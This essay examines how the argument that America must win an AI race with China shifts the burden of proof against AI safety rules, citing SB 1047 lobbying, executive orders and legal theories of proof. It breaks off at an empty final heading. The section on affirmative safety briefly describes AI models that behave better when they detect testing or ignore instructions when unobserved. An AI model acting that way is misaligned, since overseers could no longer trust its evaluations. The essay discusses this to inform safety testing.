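# The AI Race Argument and the Burden of Proof on Safety

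## The argument from a race with China, and who makes it

Companies, campaigners and officials often use the AI race argument to oppose safety rules on artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that the United States is in a race with China that it must not lose, and that rules slow American developers down. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a version of this argument in an August 2025 letter about California's AI safety rules. OpenAI (2025) wrote that companies in China were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit from regulations that burdened their American competitors. It asked its reader to imagine the Space Race if California's aerospace industry had been under rules that held back innovation. It wanted the state to follow the standards that the United States and the European Union were adopting.

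*Race framing* means describing AI development as a contest with a rival, a finish line and a winner. The *race argument* is the inference from that description to a policy conclusion, usually that lawmakers should drop, weaken or delay a safety measure. People can accept the framing without drawing the inference. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in May 2026 for stricter export controls (limits on selling other countries advanced chips or the equipment to make them) to strengthen the American lead over China. In the same week, it backed an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI developers, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

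### What the dispute is about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind that can write essays and computer programs and answer chemistry questions. The group changes quickly. In August 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) counted at least three models above a computing threshold that California legislators wanted to use, up from none sixteen months earlier.

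The threshold came from Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to develop. The bill combined several safety measures, which are rules or practices that aim to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI, such as testing, disclosure, audits, licensing or a slower pace. Developers would have had to test the covered models for catastrophic risks before release and keep the ability to shut them down, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*. Andreessen Horowitz objected to three other requirements: a written safety protocol with yearly reviews, an outside auditor, and a statement of the model's risks that the developer would sign under penalty of perjury.

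Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, want more time mainly for reasons unrelated to China. They worry that companies will build systems more capable than their human supervisors before anyone knows how to make such systems dependable. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe alignment as brittle and incomplete even for current language models, and think it reckless to go far beyond those models with methods that do not yet work on them. Testing systems and fixing the problems found take time, and a developer afraid of coming second has a motive to cut both short. Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, complained on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Responsible Statecraft, *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*), though he was describing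 commercial pressure rather than competition with China.

Some officials have weighed the same risk and reached the opposite conclusion. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### A race between companies and a race between states

American AI companies race one another for customers, staff and investment, while the American and Chinese governments compete for military and economic power. Advocates have often used the argument about competition between governments to protect a company. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), took notes into a Senate hearing. They included a reply to any proposal to split up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Press photographers photographed the page, and Quartz's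 *Zuckerberg's talking points* reported it.

Three years later the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, argued that a set of antitrust bills in Congress threatened national security. Twelve former security officials then made a similar argument in a letter. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, citing a Politico investigation, reports that all twelve had ties to organisations that were linked to those companies or received money from them.

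The two races are connected. Most breakthroughs in AI come from industry, so a government that wants the best AI for its armed forces depends on private firms. But arguing from one race to the other requires a further premise, that whatever harms an American company also harms America. A break-up would have hurt Facebook, but it is much less clear that it would have hurt American AI. President Biden took the opposite view in his 2021 executive order on competition, which said that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

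People also make the reverse substitution and treat a company's progress as its country's. When the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI (2025) called the release "a gauge of the state of this competition", meaning the competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party.

A foreign rival is useful to a company that opposes regulation. A rule that binds all American developers equally puts none of them behind the others, so anyone who objects to it on competitive grounds has to point to a competitor it doesn't cover.

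### From the 2017 plan to the super PACs

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued an AI plan that called for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan also called for AI laws and a capacity for safety assessment by 2025, but Americans quote that part less often. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, says that fear of losing an AI race to China began with this plan.

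Technology companies soon took up the argument. At a Senate hearing in April 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help. Zuckerberg accepted that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but said American firms still had to be able to innovate in those areas, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors", according to the official record of the US Congress. This was a mild form of the argument, since he accepted a rule and asked only that it leave room for innovation.

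The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, gave the idea official standing. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries chose the commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021). In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade if it did not act. They asked for more research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. On the day the report was released, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed it in *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

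Up to this point, the US government used the race framing mostly to justify spending and restrictions on China. The Biden administration tightened the restrictions in October 2022 with broad controls on chip exports. Some of its officials came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over all rivals.

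In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 used the race with China as an argument against a safety bill. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of the campaign, the firm also hired a close adviser of Governor Gavin Newsom as a lobbyist. Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", so this was "the worst time" for "unproven and arbitrary burdens". Most of the letter, though, is about costs to start-ups, vague wording, criminal penalties and the US Constitution.

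OpenAI (2024) was more conciliatory, supporting the bill's aim of safe development but wanting the federal government to make the rules, partly because a clear federal framework would help preserve the American advantage over "countries like China". Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Several well-known AI scientists, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, also opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) lists the opponents' complaints, including vague language, harm to open-source developers and the risk of a Chinese lead. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, credits the investors with a "winning crusade", but China was only one of the reasons they had given for opposing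 the bill.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required basic safety reporting from developers. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the release proved Trump right, because Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same.

In March OpenAI sent the administration its proposals for a national AI plan. It asked for *preemption*, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies that volunteered to work with federal testers would gain protection from state rules on frontier models, and OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example. It wrote that the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures risked undermining American leadership. It also asked that American developers be allowed to train on copyrighted material.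 If Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". It wanted faster permits for data centres too, with a possible national security waiver from environmental review. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document. OpenAI used competition with China to justify all three requests, but only preemption bears directly on safety measures.

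The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July under the title "Winning the Race". It opens with the sentence "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The next sentence says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "economic and military benefits", although the government's *AI Action Plan* web page uses "security" instead of "military". The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state regulation of AI. Business leaders approved of the plan. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, praising its "mission to win the AI race".

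The argument then moved into election spending. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that Leading the Future raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and that Meta created two super PACs of its own. By May 2026 committees aligned with OpenAI and with Anthropic were spending millions against each other.

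OpenAI's position had shifted by then. It joined Anthropic in supporting the Illinois bill, and Chris Lehane, the executive who had signed its 2025 proposals, suggested a global AI governance system that might include China. Axios attributes the companies' support for state laws to realism, because similar rules in several large states would give them something close to the national standard that Congress had not provided.

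### Who makes the argument, and what they gain

Model developers and their investors gain most directly from lighter rules. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI development firms. Meta funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements. Responsible Statecraft puts Meta's contribution at more than $85 million. The group's chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

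Defence contractors gain from framing AI as a race even where no safety rule is at stake. After Trump's inauguration, Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI systems, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". The company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive says that either America or its adversaries will "own AI", has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

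People who argue from a race with China disagree about what would count as winning it. Chip sellers use the argument to reach a conclusion that Anthropic rejects. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks likewise defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Under the Biden administration, winning had meant keeping advanced chips out of China.

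Officials and think tanks are harder to sort by interest, because people and money move between them and the industry. Two of Trump's senior AI appointees came from the industry, Michael Kratsios from Scale AI and Sriram Krishnan from Andreessen Horowitz. After the national security commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project with the commission's leadership and goals. Two research organisations close to Biden's export controls, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks.

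Transformer discloses that its main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Critics of the race argument therefore have backers with positions of their own. One of the foundation's causes is the catastrophic risk that safety measures are supposed to reduce. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a more restrained American foreign policy.

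Many people who make the argument plainly believe it. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has warned that a country that falls behind China in AI will fall behind everywhere. Outside observers generally told The Hill in July 2025 that the administration was not exaggerating the race or its importance. There are also signs of salesmanship. In 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites.

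An interest of this kind is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Andreessen Horowitz stood to gain a lot from telling Wiener in August 2024 that Chinese companies were catching up, and it cited a single newspaper article as evidence. Less than six months later, DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI, a competitor, judged to be at best on par with several American models. Andreessen Horowitz was broadly right about the gap, but it had not shown that testing and audits under SB 1047 would change it.

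## What a burden of proof is and how it can be moved

A burden of proof is a duty to supply adequate evidence for a claim. If the person who carries it fails, the other side's position stands. Who carried the burden determines how much the evidence missing from Andreessen Horowitz's letter mattered. Opponents of SB 1047 fell short if they had to prove that the bill would do damage, but if Senator Wiener had to prove that it would do none, opponents only needed to raise a doubt.

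### The parts of a burden

Lawyers have worked out these ideas in the most detail. The *burden of production* is the duty to present evidence on a point. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden, and the *default* is what happens if neither side proves its case. In most lawsuits, the default is that the defendant pays nothing.

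The outcome of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) depended entirely on which side had the burden of persuasion. Brian Schaffer was a Maryland boy with learning disabilities. His parents thought the public school district's plan for him was inadequate, so they sent him to a private school and tried to recover the fees. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then decided that the district had the burden. The administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court placed the burden on the side seeking relief, which was the family, so they lost.

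The burden of production can move during a case while the burden of persuasion stays put. Michigan Courts' *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production* gives the example of a defendant who offers evidence for a defence. The plaintiff, who has had the burden of persuasion on the claim from the start, must then produce evidence in reply.

Civil courts usually require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than false. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this default in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). Some cases require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, explains the criminal standard on the grounds that convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one.

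### How likely a harm has to be

In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan turned that thought into a formula, which students can find in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. The same reasoning works for safety measures. Legislators can make two mistakes. They can adopt a measure that turns out to be needless, at a cost *A*, or they can reject a measure and suffer a harm that it would have prevented, at a cost *B*. Let *p* be the probability that the harm will occur without the measure. The expected cost of wrongly adopting it is (1 − *p*) × *A*, and the expected cost of wrongly rejecting it is *p* × *B*. Adopting the measure is the better choice when

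*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which is the same as *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

The quantity on the right is the *decision threshold*, the probability of harm above which a safety measure is worth adopting. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a needless measure, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Legislators should then adopt the measure at a 2% risk, even though they will probably never need it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the civil standard. The old saying that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted implies that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%.

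*B* is the harm that the measure would prevent, minus the cost of the measure. If a measure costs 1 and would completely prevent a harm of 101, *B* is 100, which gives the 1% threshold above. If it would prevent only a quarter of the harm, the threshold rises to about 4%. Opponents of a measure can therefore argue that the risk is small, that the measure would not work, or that it costs too much. Any advantage lost to a foreign rival counts as part of the cost.

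One weakness of the formula is that its result depends heavily on the starting belief. Koppl (2018) makes this point in *Comment on Laudan*, an economist's reply to a proposal for convicting repeat offenders on weaker evidence. If the standard is 70% and jurors begin more than 70% sure of guilt, they could convict someone even when the main evidence in court favours the defendant. The same arithmetic applies to a 1% threshold for a safety measure. A legislator who begins with a 5% estimate of the risk should keep supporting the measure unless tests give a result that is at least five times likelier from a safe system than from a dangerous one. This is much less sensible if the 5% was a guess than if it had a good basis.

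Koppl also warns that people change their behavior in response to the standard of proof. If former felons become easier to convict, the police have more reason to pin unsolved crimes on them. Regulators with a low threshold might likewise look for small risks to justify rules they want for other reasons.

One difficulty with Kaplan's approach is that a court often cannot find someone partly liable in proportion to the evidence, as the MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out. This is less of a problem in policy, because legislators can pass a cheap measure when the risk is too low to justify an expensive one.

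### When the burden decides the outcome

Everyone who accepts a threshold of 1% should support the measure if the evidence puts the risk between 3% and 10%, and reject it if the evidence puts the risk below 0.1%. The burden of proof makes no difference in either case. It matters if the evidence only narrows the risk to somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. Supporters then can't show that the risk exceeds the threshold, and opponents can't show that it doesn't, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

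Courts seldom find the evidence evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court expected this to happen in very few cases, and Driscoll (2005), then the Massachusetts education commissioner, told schools the same after the ruling. The evidence is more likely to be evenly balanced in disputes about catastrophic risks from AI, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10–25%, and others in the field put it far lower.

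Solum distinguishes *risk*, where people can estimate the probabilities and choose the option with the best expected result, from *ignorance*, where they have no basis for an estimate. Under ignorance, they could assume that every possibility is equally likely, but the answer then depends on how they divide up the possibilities. An outcome gets a probability of one half if they list two possibilities and one third if they list three. They could instead choose the option with the least bad worst case, or the one with the best possible outcome. Solum finds no general argument that any of these strategies is more rational than the others.

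Solum illustrates the problem with a company that shreds its files under a routine policy a few days before a competitor sues it. Nobody can know whether the files would have helped the competitor. Whichever side has to prove what was in them will probably lose, and a judge cannot justify the choice of who bears that burden by saying that it makes a correct verdict more likely. Solum suggests instead that putting the burden on the company would give companies a reason to preserve evidence. It might also be fairer, because the company let the files be shredded when it could see a legal dispute coming.

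### Presumptions outside the courtroom

Political arguments also have burdens of proof, though no judge assigns them. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote on rhetoric, described a *presumption* as a position that stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. He did not mean that the position was probably true. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) quotes two of his presumptions that bear on regulation. One is a "Presumption against every Change". The other is a presumption against restrictions. Whately held that "every Restriction is in itself an evil", so people who defend one must prove that it is necessary.

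A new AI safety law is both a change and a restriction, so the presumption against change and the presumption against restriction both count against it. When Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements, the two presumptions conflicted, because the revocation changed the existing rules but also removed a restriction. Whately left the question of which presumption was stronger to common sense. A powerful new model is also a change, although his presumption against change is easier to apply to laws than to products.

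The logician Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that nobody has the authority to set such rules for everyday argument. Someone who puts the burden in the wrong place faces no penalty, except that the claim goes untested and a careful audience stays unconvinced. This is a fair description of politics, where a speaker can move the burden by talking as if the other side already had it, and it will stay there if nobody objects.

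Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, repeats Whately's advice that someone facing an unproved accusation should ask for proof before offering a defence, because a weak defence can make the accusation look stronger than it was. Whately compares defending too early to an army leaving a fort it could hold to fight in the open.

The legal scholar Richard Gaskins thought that modern debate relied far too much on such moves. "I win my argument," says an advocate in the publisher's summary of his *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (Gaskins, 1995), "unless you can prove that I am wrong." Klass and Faigenbaum (1994), in *The Enlightenment of Dialectics*, report his view that these arguments deepen divisions. Each side can claim victory from the same lack of evidence, so neither has much reason to look for any.

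### Approval before sale, or sale until harm

American law gives medicines and software opposite defaults. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. Most software companies can release a product without such permission and keep selling it until a court or regulator finds that it has done harm or broken a rule.

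Other dangerous industries work more like medicine. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites the American rule that nuclear reactor designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts aircraft certification with AI, where organisations usually assume that a deployment is acceptable "until something goes wrong".

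That default has become less clear for frontier AI. According to ARI (2026), an American group with its own plan for federal AI rules, the Trump administration now regularly blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A developer whose release is blocked this way bears a burden of proof without knowing what standard it must meet.

Small procedural details can also reverse a default. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require pre-release testing of AI models by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. The centre could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the centre missed a deadline. So although the law would require a test, the default would favour the developer whenever the government ran out of time or staff.

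Defenders of the *precautionary principle* prefer to act before the evidence is complete because, they argue, proof of harm may arrive only when it is too late to undo the harm. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

Stronger versions also require whoever creates a risk to prove that it is acceptable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies one such version to AI. It draws on Judge Weeramantry, who dissented when the International Court of Justice turned down New Zealand's request to reopen its case over French nuclear tests. He thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when the party that might cause irreversible harm held most of the information about it. On this view, governments should not let developers sell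 AI products until the potential harms are fully understood.

The main objection to the strong principle, pressed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that caution also has risks. A regulator who delays a good drug leaves patients untreated. If every risky option needs proof of safety, the strong principle rules out both the drug and the delay. Supporters of the principle act as if *A* were zero in the threshold, so that any possibility of harm is enough to justify caution. The Rio version avoids this because it is limited to cost-effective measures, but it doesn't specify how much evidence those measures need.

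*Permissionless innovation* is the opposite default. Adam Thierer, its best-known defender, argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He reasons that nobody can predict all the good uses of an invention, and that the public never sees the benefits of products that regulators blocked. He also argues that society can deal with most problems as they appear, through courts, competition and specific rules.

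That works well when people can notice a harm, trace it and repair it. The main objection is that some harms cannot be noticed, traced or repaired. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. It proposes strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Developers could still release models without permission but would lose one of their main defences in court.

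### Making the case for safety first

Under the *affirmative safety* approach that Wasil and colleagues propose, developers of high-risk AI would have to give evidence that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. Their example limits are a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and the same chance of AI systems escaping human control. This would move the burden of proof to developers, since under most current rules someone else has to show that the risk is too high.

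Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of technical evidence. Developers can test what a model does, study its internal workings, or show that they trained it in a way that rules out certain behaviour. Tests of behaviour are the easiest to run, but a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest a harder exercise in which researchers build two models that give identical answers, one of which has learned to ignore instructions when it infers that the evaluator is not paying attention. The developer would have to work out which model is which by examining only their internal workings. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from the detailed study of neural activations that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

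Engineers in nuclear power and aviation already put such evidence into a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that the system is "safe enough in a given operational context". The context matters because a model might be safe enough to answer customers' questions but not to run a laboratory. Safety engineers also keep the case up to date until the system is retired, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Someone has to check the work, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for governments to build the expertise to do so.

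The most serious difficulty is that developers may be unable to show honestly that their models are safe. *Position* (2026) argues that current tests of behaviour cannot verify the absence of deception or hidden objectives, although new rules increasingly rely on them to do so. If a regulator demanded proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt today, it might in effect ban frontier models. Supporters of that standard could answer that a company has no right to release a product it cannot show to be safe. But they would then have to defend a ban, which has far greater drawbacks than a testing requirement.

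An online proposal, *Shifting the burden of proof*, would require developers to supply evidence, though not proof, that a model is safe, and a government body would review it. One reader of a companion post, *Reframing the burden of proof*, preferred the phrase "burden of evidence", because in practice developers would report how hard they had looked for problems and that they had found none. Another reader worried that strict rules would hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one build AGI first.

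How heavy the burden is therefore depends largely on the standard. It is far harder for a developer to prove that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 than just to describe its tests. American states have mostly chosen light burdens. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law.

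### Who should carry the burden

Courts usually start from the rule that whoever asks for a change must justify it. Justice Ginsburg accepted that rule in her dissent in the Schaffer case, but she thought that policy, convenience and fairness could justify putting the burden on the other side. In disputes about AI, the main considerations of this kind are who holds the evidence, who creates the risk and which mistake would be worse.

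The maxim "He who asserts must prove", which Walton quotes, only requires people to support their own claims, and both sides of a dispute over a safety measure make claims. Advocates of the measure assert that it is needed. A developer that offers a model to the public implies that the model is reasonably safe to use, and an opponent of the measure may claim that it would make America lose its lead.

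Developers hold most of the evidence about whether their AI systems are safe. The Schaffers made the same point about their school district, and the Supreme Court called it their most plausible argument but rejected it because parents already had a right to see the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation. The ruling suggests two remedies for AI. Lawmakers can put the burden of proof on the developer, or they can leave it where it is and give outsiders access to the evidence through disclosure rules and audits. Solum's example of shredded files suggests a reason to shift the burden as well, because a developer that benefits from missing evidence has less reason to run the tests that would produce it.

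Developers also create the risk and profit from it. The Future of Life Institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which the law treats as unusually dangerous even when people take care. AI models fit this category less well, because much of the feared damage would come from criminals who misuse them, and a single model can have millions of harmless uses. The comparison makes more sense for a narrow group of the most capable models than for software in general.

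The harm done by each mistake also varies from case to case. If an AI model recommends a bad restaurant, the user wastes an evening, and requiring government approval would do far more harm than it prevented. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a missed harm might be thousands of times worse than a needless test. That is a good reason to put the burden on the developer, though it does not by itself justify a standard that no developer can meet.

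### Fair moves and fallacies

An *argument from ignorance* treats a lack of proof against a claim as proof of the claim. The textbook chapter *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance* (CAUL OER Collective) gives the example of a pesticide manufacturer who declares a product safe because a critic has no evidence that it isn't. A critic who declares the product dangerous because the manufacturer has not proved it safe makes the same mistake.

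People can reasonably decide how to act without proof. In Walton's example, a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should handle it as if it were. He has learned nothing about the gun, but the precaution takes little effort and a mistake could kill someone. Tuzet (2015) explains that a presumption or burden of proof determines what people should treat as true, which may differ from what is true. So a regulator may fairly refuse to approve a model because its developer has not shown that it is safe, but the refusal does not justify claiming that the model is dangerous.

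Missing evidence can also be evidence if someone has searched properly. In another of Walton's cases, a thorough FBI investigation finds no sign that a man is a Soviet spy, and the investigators reasonably conclude that he probably isn't one. By the same reasoning, if months of careful testing find no dangerous ability in a model, that is some evidence that it has none, but an afternoon of testing would provide very little. Anyone who says there is no evidence that a safety rule would slow developers down, or no evidence that it wouldn't, should also say how hard people have looked.

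A *false dilemma* leaves out options, as would the claim that California had to pass SB 1047 or wait for a disaster. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, Governor Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he refused to settle for a bill without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". That put a burden on the bill's supporters, and he did not say how much analysis would be enough. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

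## How talk of a race moves the burden

A single remark about a race can move the burden of proof. On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind said they would support a coordinated slowdown of AI development (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, 2026). The next day a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Supporters of a slowdown now had to show that it wouldn't end the American lead, although Trump had offered no evidence that it would.

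Talk of a race can move the burden in at least six ways, and a single speech often combines several of them.

### What "win the race" takes for granted

A *presupposition* is an assumption that a sentence relies on but does not assert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes one test for it, which is to deny the sentence or turn it into a question and see whether the assumption remains. "America is winning the AI race", "America isn't winning the AI race" and "Is America winning the AI race?" all presuppose that there is an AI race, and the metaphor also implies a finish line and a prize.

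In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) compared a conversation to a baseball game, with a running score that includes whatever everyone currently takes for granted. If someone says "All Fred's children are asleep" to people who didn't know that Fred had children, they usually start assuming that he has some. Lewis called this a *rule of accommodation*, under which the missing presupposition "springs into existence" as long as nobody objects. Baseball has no such rule. A batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of four has broken the rules, and the walk doesn't create a fourth ball. Lewis also noticed that debaters try to get their opponents to presuppose parts of the case in dispute.

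For example, Trump wrote in his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), that a national framework could ensure that the United States "wins the AI race, as we must". This implies that America and its rivals are competing for the same thing, that only one of them will get it, that the others will not be able to catch up afterwards, and that America could not accept losing. All of this may be true, but each claim needs its own evidence. Trump stated elsewhere in the order that the country was in a race, so readers can dispute that claim openly, but he did not state that the race has an end or that the winner's advantage would last.

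A senator who replies that a testing rule wouldn't make America lose the race has already accepted that there is one. To dispute that, the senator has to change the subject by asking "What race?", which may sound evasive. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) argues that focusing on who is winning leaves more basic questions unasked.

### A finish line nobody names

The White House's *AI Action Plan* web page says that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". In other words, the country whose AI products the most people use will write the technical rules that others follow. This claim about market share is fairly specific, and historians of technology could help check it. Senator Ted Cruz wants America to win for a different reason, so that AI carries western values rather than authoritarian ones, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's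 *Will AI's Future be American?*. Biden's officials worried about who would build AGI first, and defence contractors talk about weapons and intelligence.

People can reasonably disagree about what the AI race is for, but the argument goes wrong when a speaker describes the stakes of one race and gives evidence about another. For example, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, might give its first owner lasting power over everyone else. Cheap Chinese models might win many customers abroad, but evidence that they are doing so is not evidence that China is close to superintelligence.

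What counts as winning the race also affects how much a safety measure would set a country back. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argues in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers* that the real danger is China flooding world markets with "good enough" AI. He expects a model with 80% of the capability at 20% of the cost to outsell the best ones. If he is right, a rule that delayed only the most capable models by a few weeks would do little harm to America's position. His argument about China would then give little reason to oppose the rule, but he also thinks strict rules would entrench Anthropic.

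Even AGI is an unclear finish line. The AI Now Institute calls it an "ever-shifting goalpost" and notes that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks anyone who talks about a lead in AI to say which capabilities they mean, how large the lead would be and how long it would last. Until they do, nobody can show that a given safety measure would leave the lead intact.

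### Harm from delay and harm from speed

On the same trip in September 2026, Trump said that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". He was predicting that AI would not cause the disasters they described, so the government did not need to guard against them. He gave no grounds for this confident forecast, though the heads of several leading AI companies had just asked for a slower pace. He did not need the same certainty about the harm from losing to China to take it seriously.

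Adam Thierer, a defender of permissionless innovation, argued similarly in his testimony for a *Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”* (Thierer, 2025). He called the rules that Europe and American states were proposing "fear-based" and said they threatened a successful American model. But a warning that regulation will ruin an industry also expresses a fear about the future. Thierer supports his with evidence of the weakness of Europe's technology sector, although Europe differs from America in many ways besides regulation.

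Trump's executive order turned this double standard into a procedure. It told the Secretary of Commerce to publish, within 90 days, an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones, and it let the Secretary also list laws that promote innovation. It doesn't require an estimate of the harm these laws prevent. A new Justice Department task force would challenge state laws in court, and states with onerous laws could lose some federal broadband money. But the order forbids the administration's proposed federal law to override state protections for children, and it doesn't require states to prove first that these protections are needed.

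Speakers who treat the loss of the lead as certain also overstate the expected harm of a safety measure. The harm from losing the lead should be multiplied by the chance that the measure would cause the loss. If losing the lead would do 1,000 units of harm and a testing rule has a 1% chance of causing the loss, this adds 10 units to the rule's expected harm.

### Full speed or defeat

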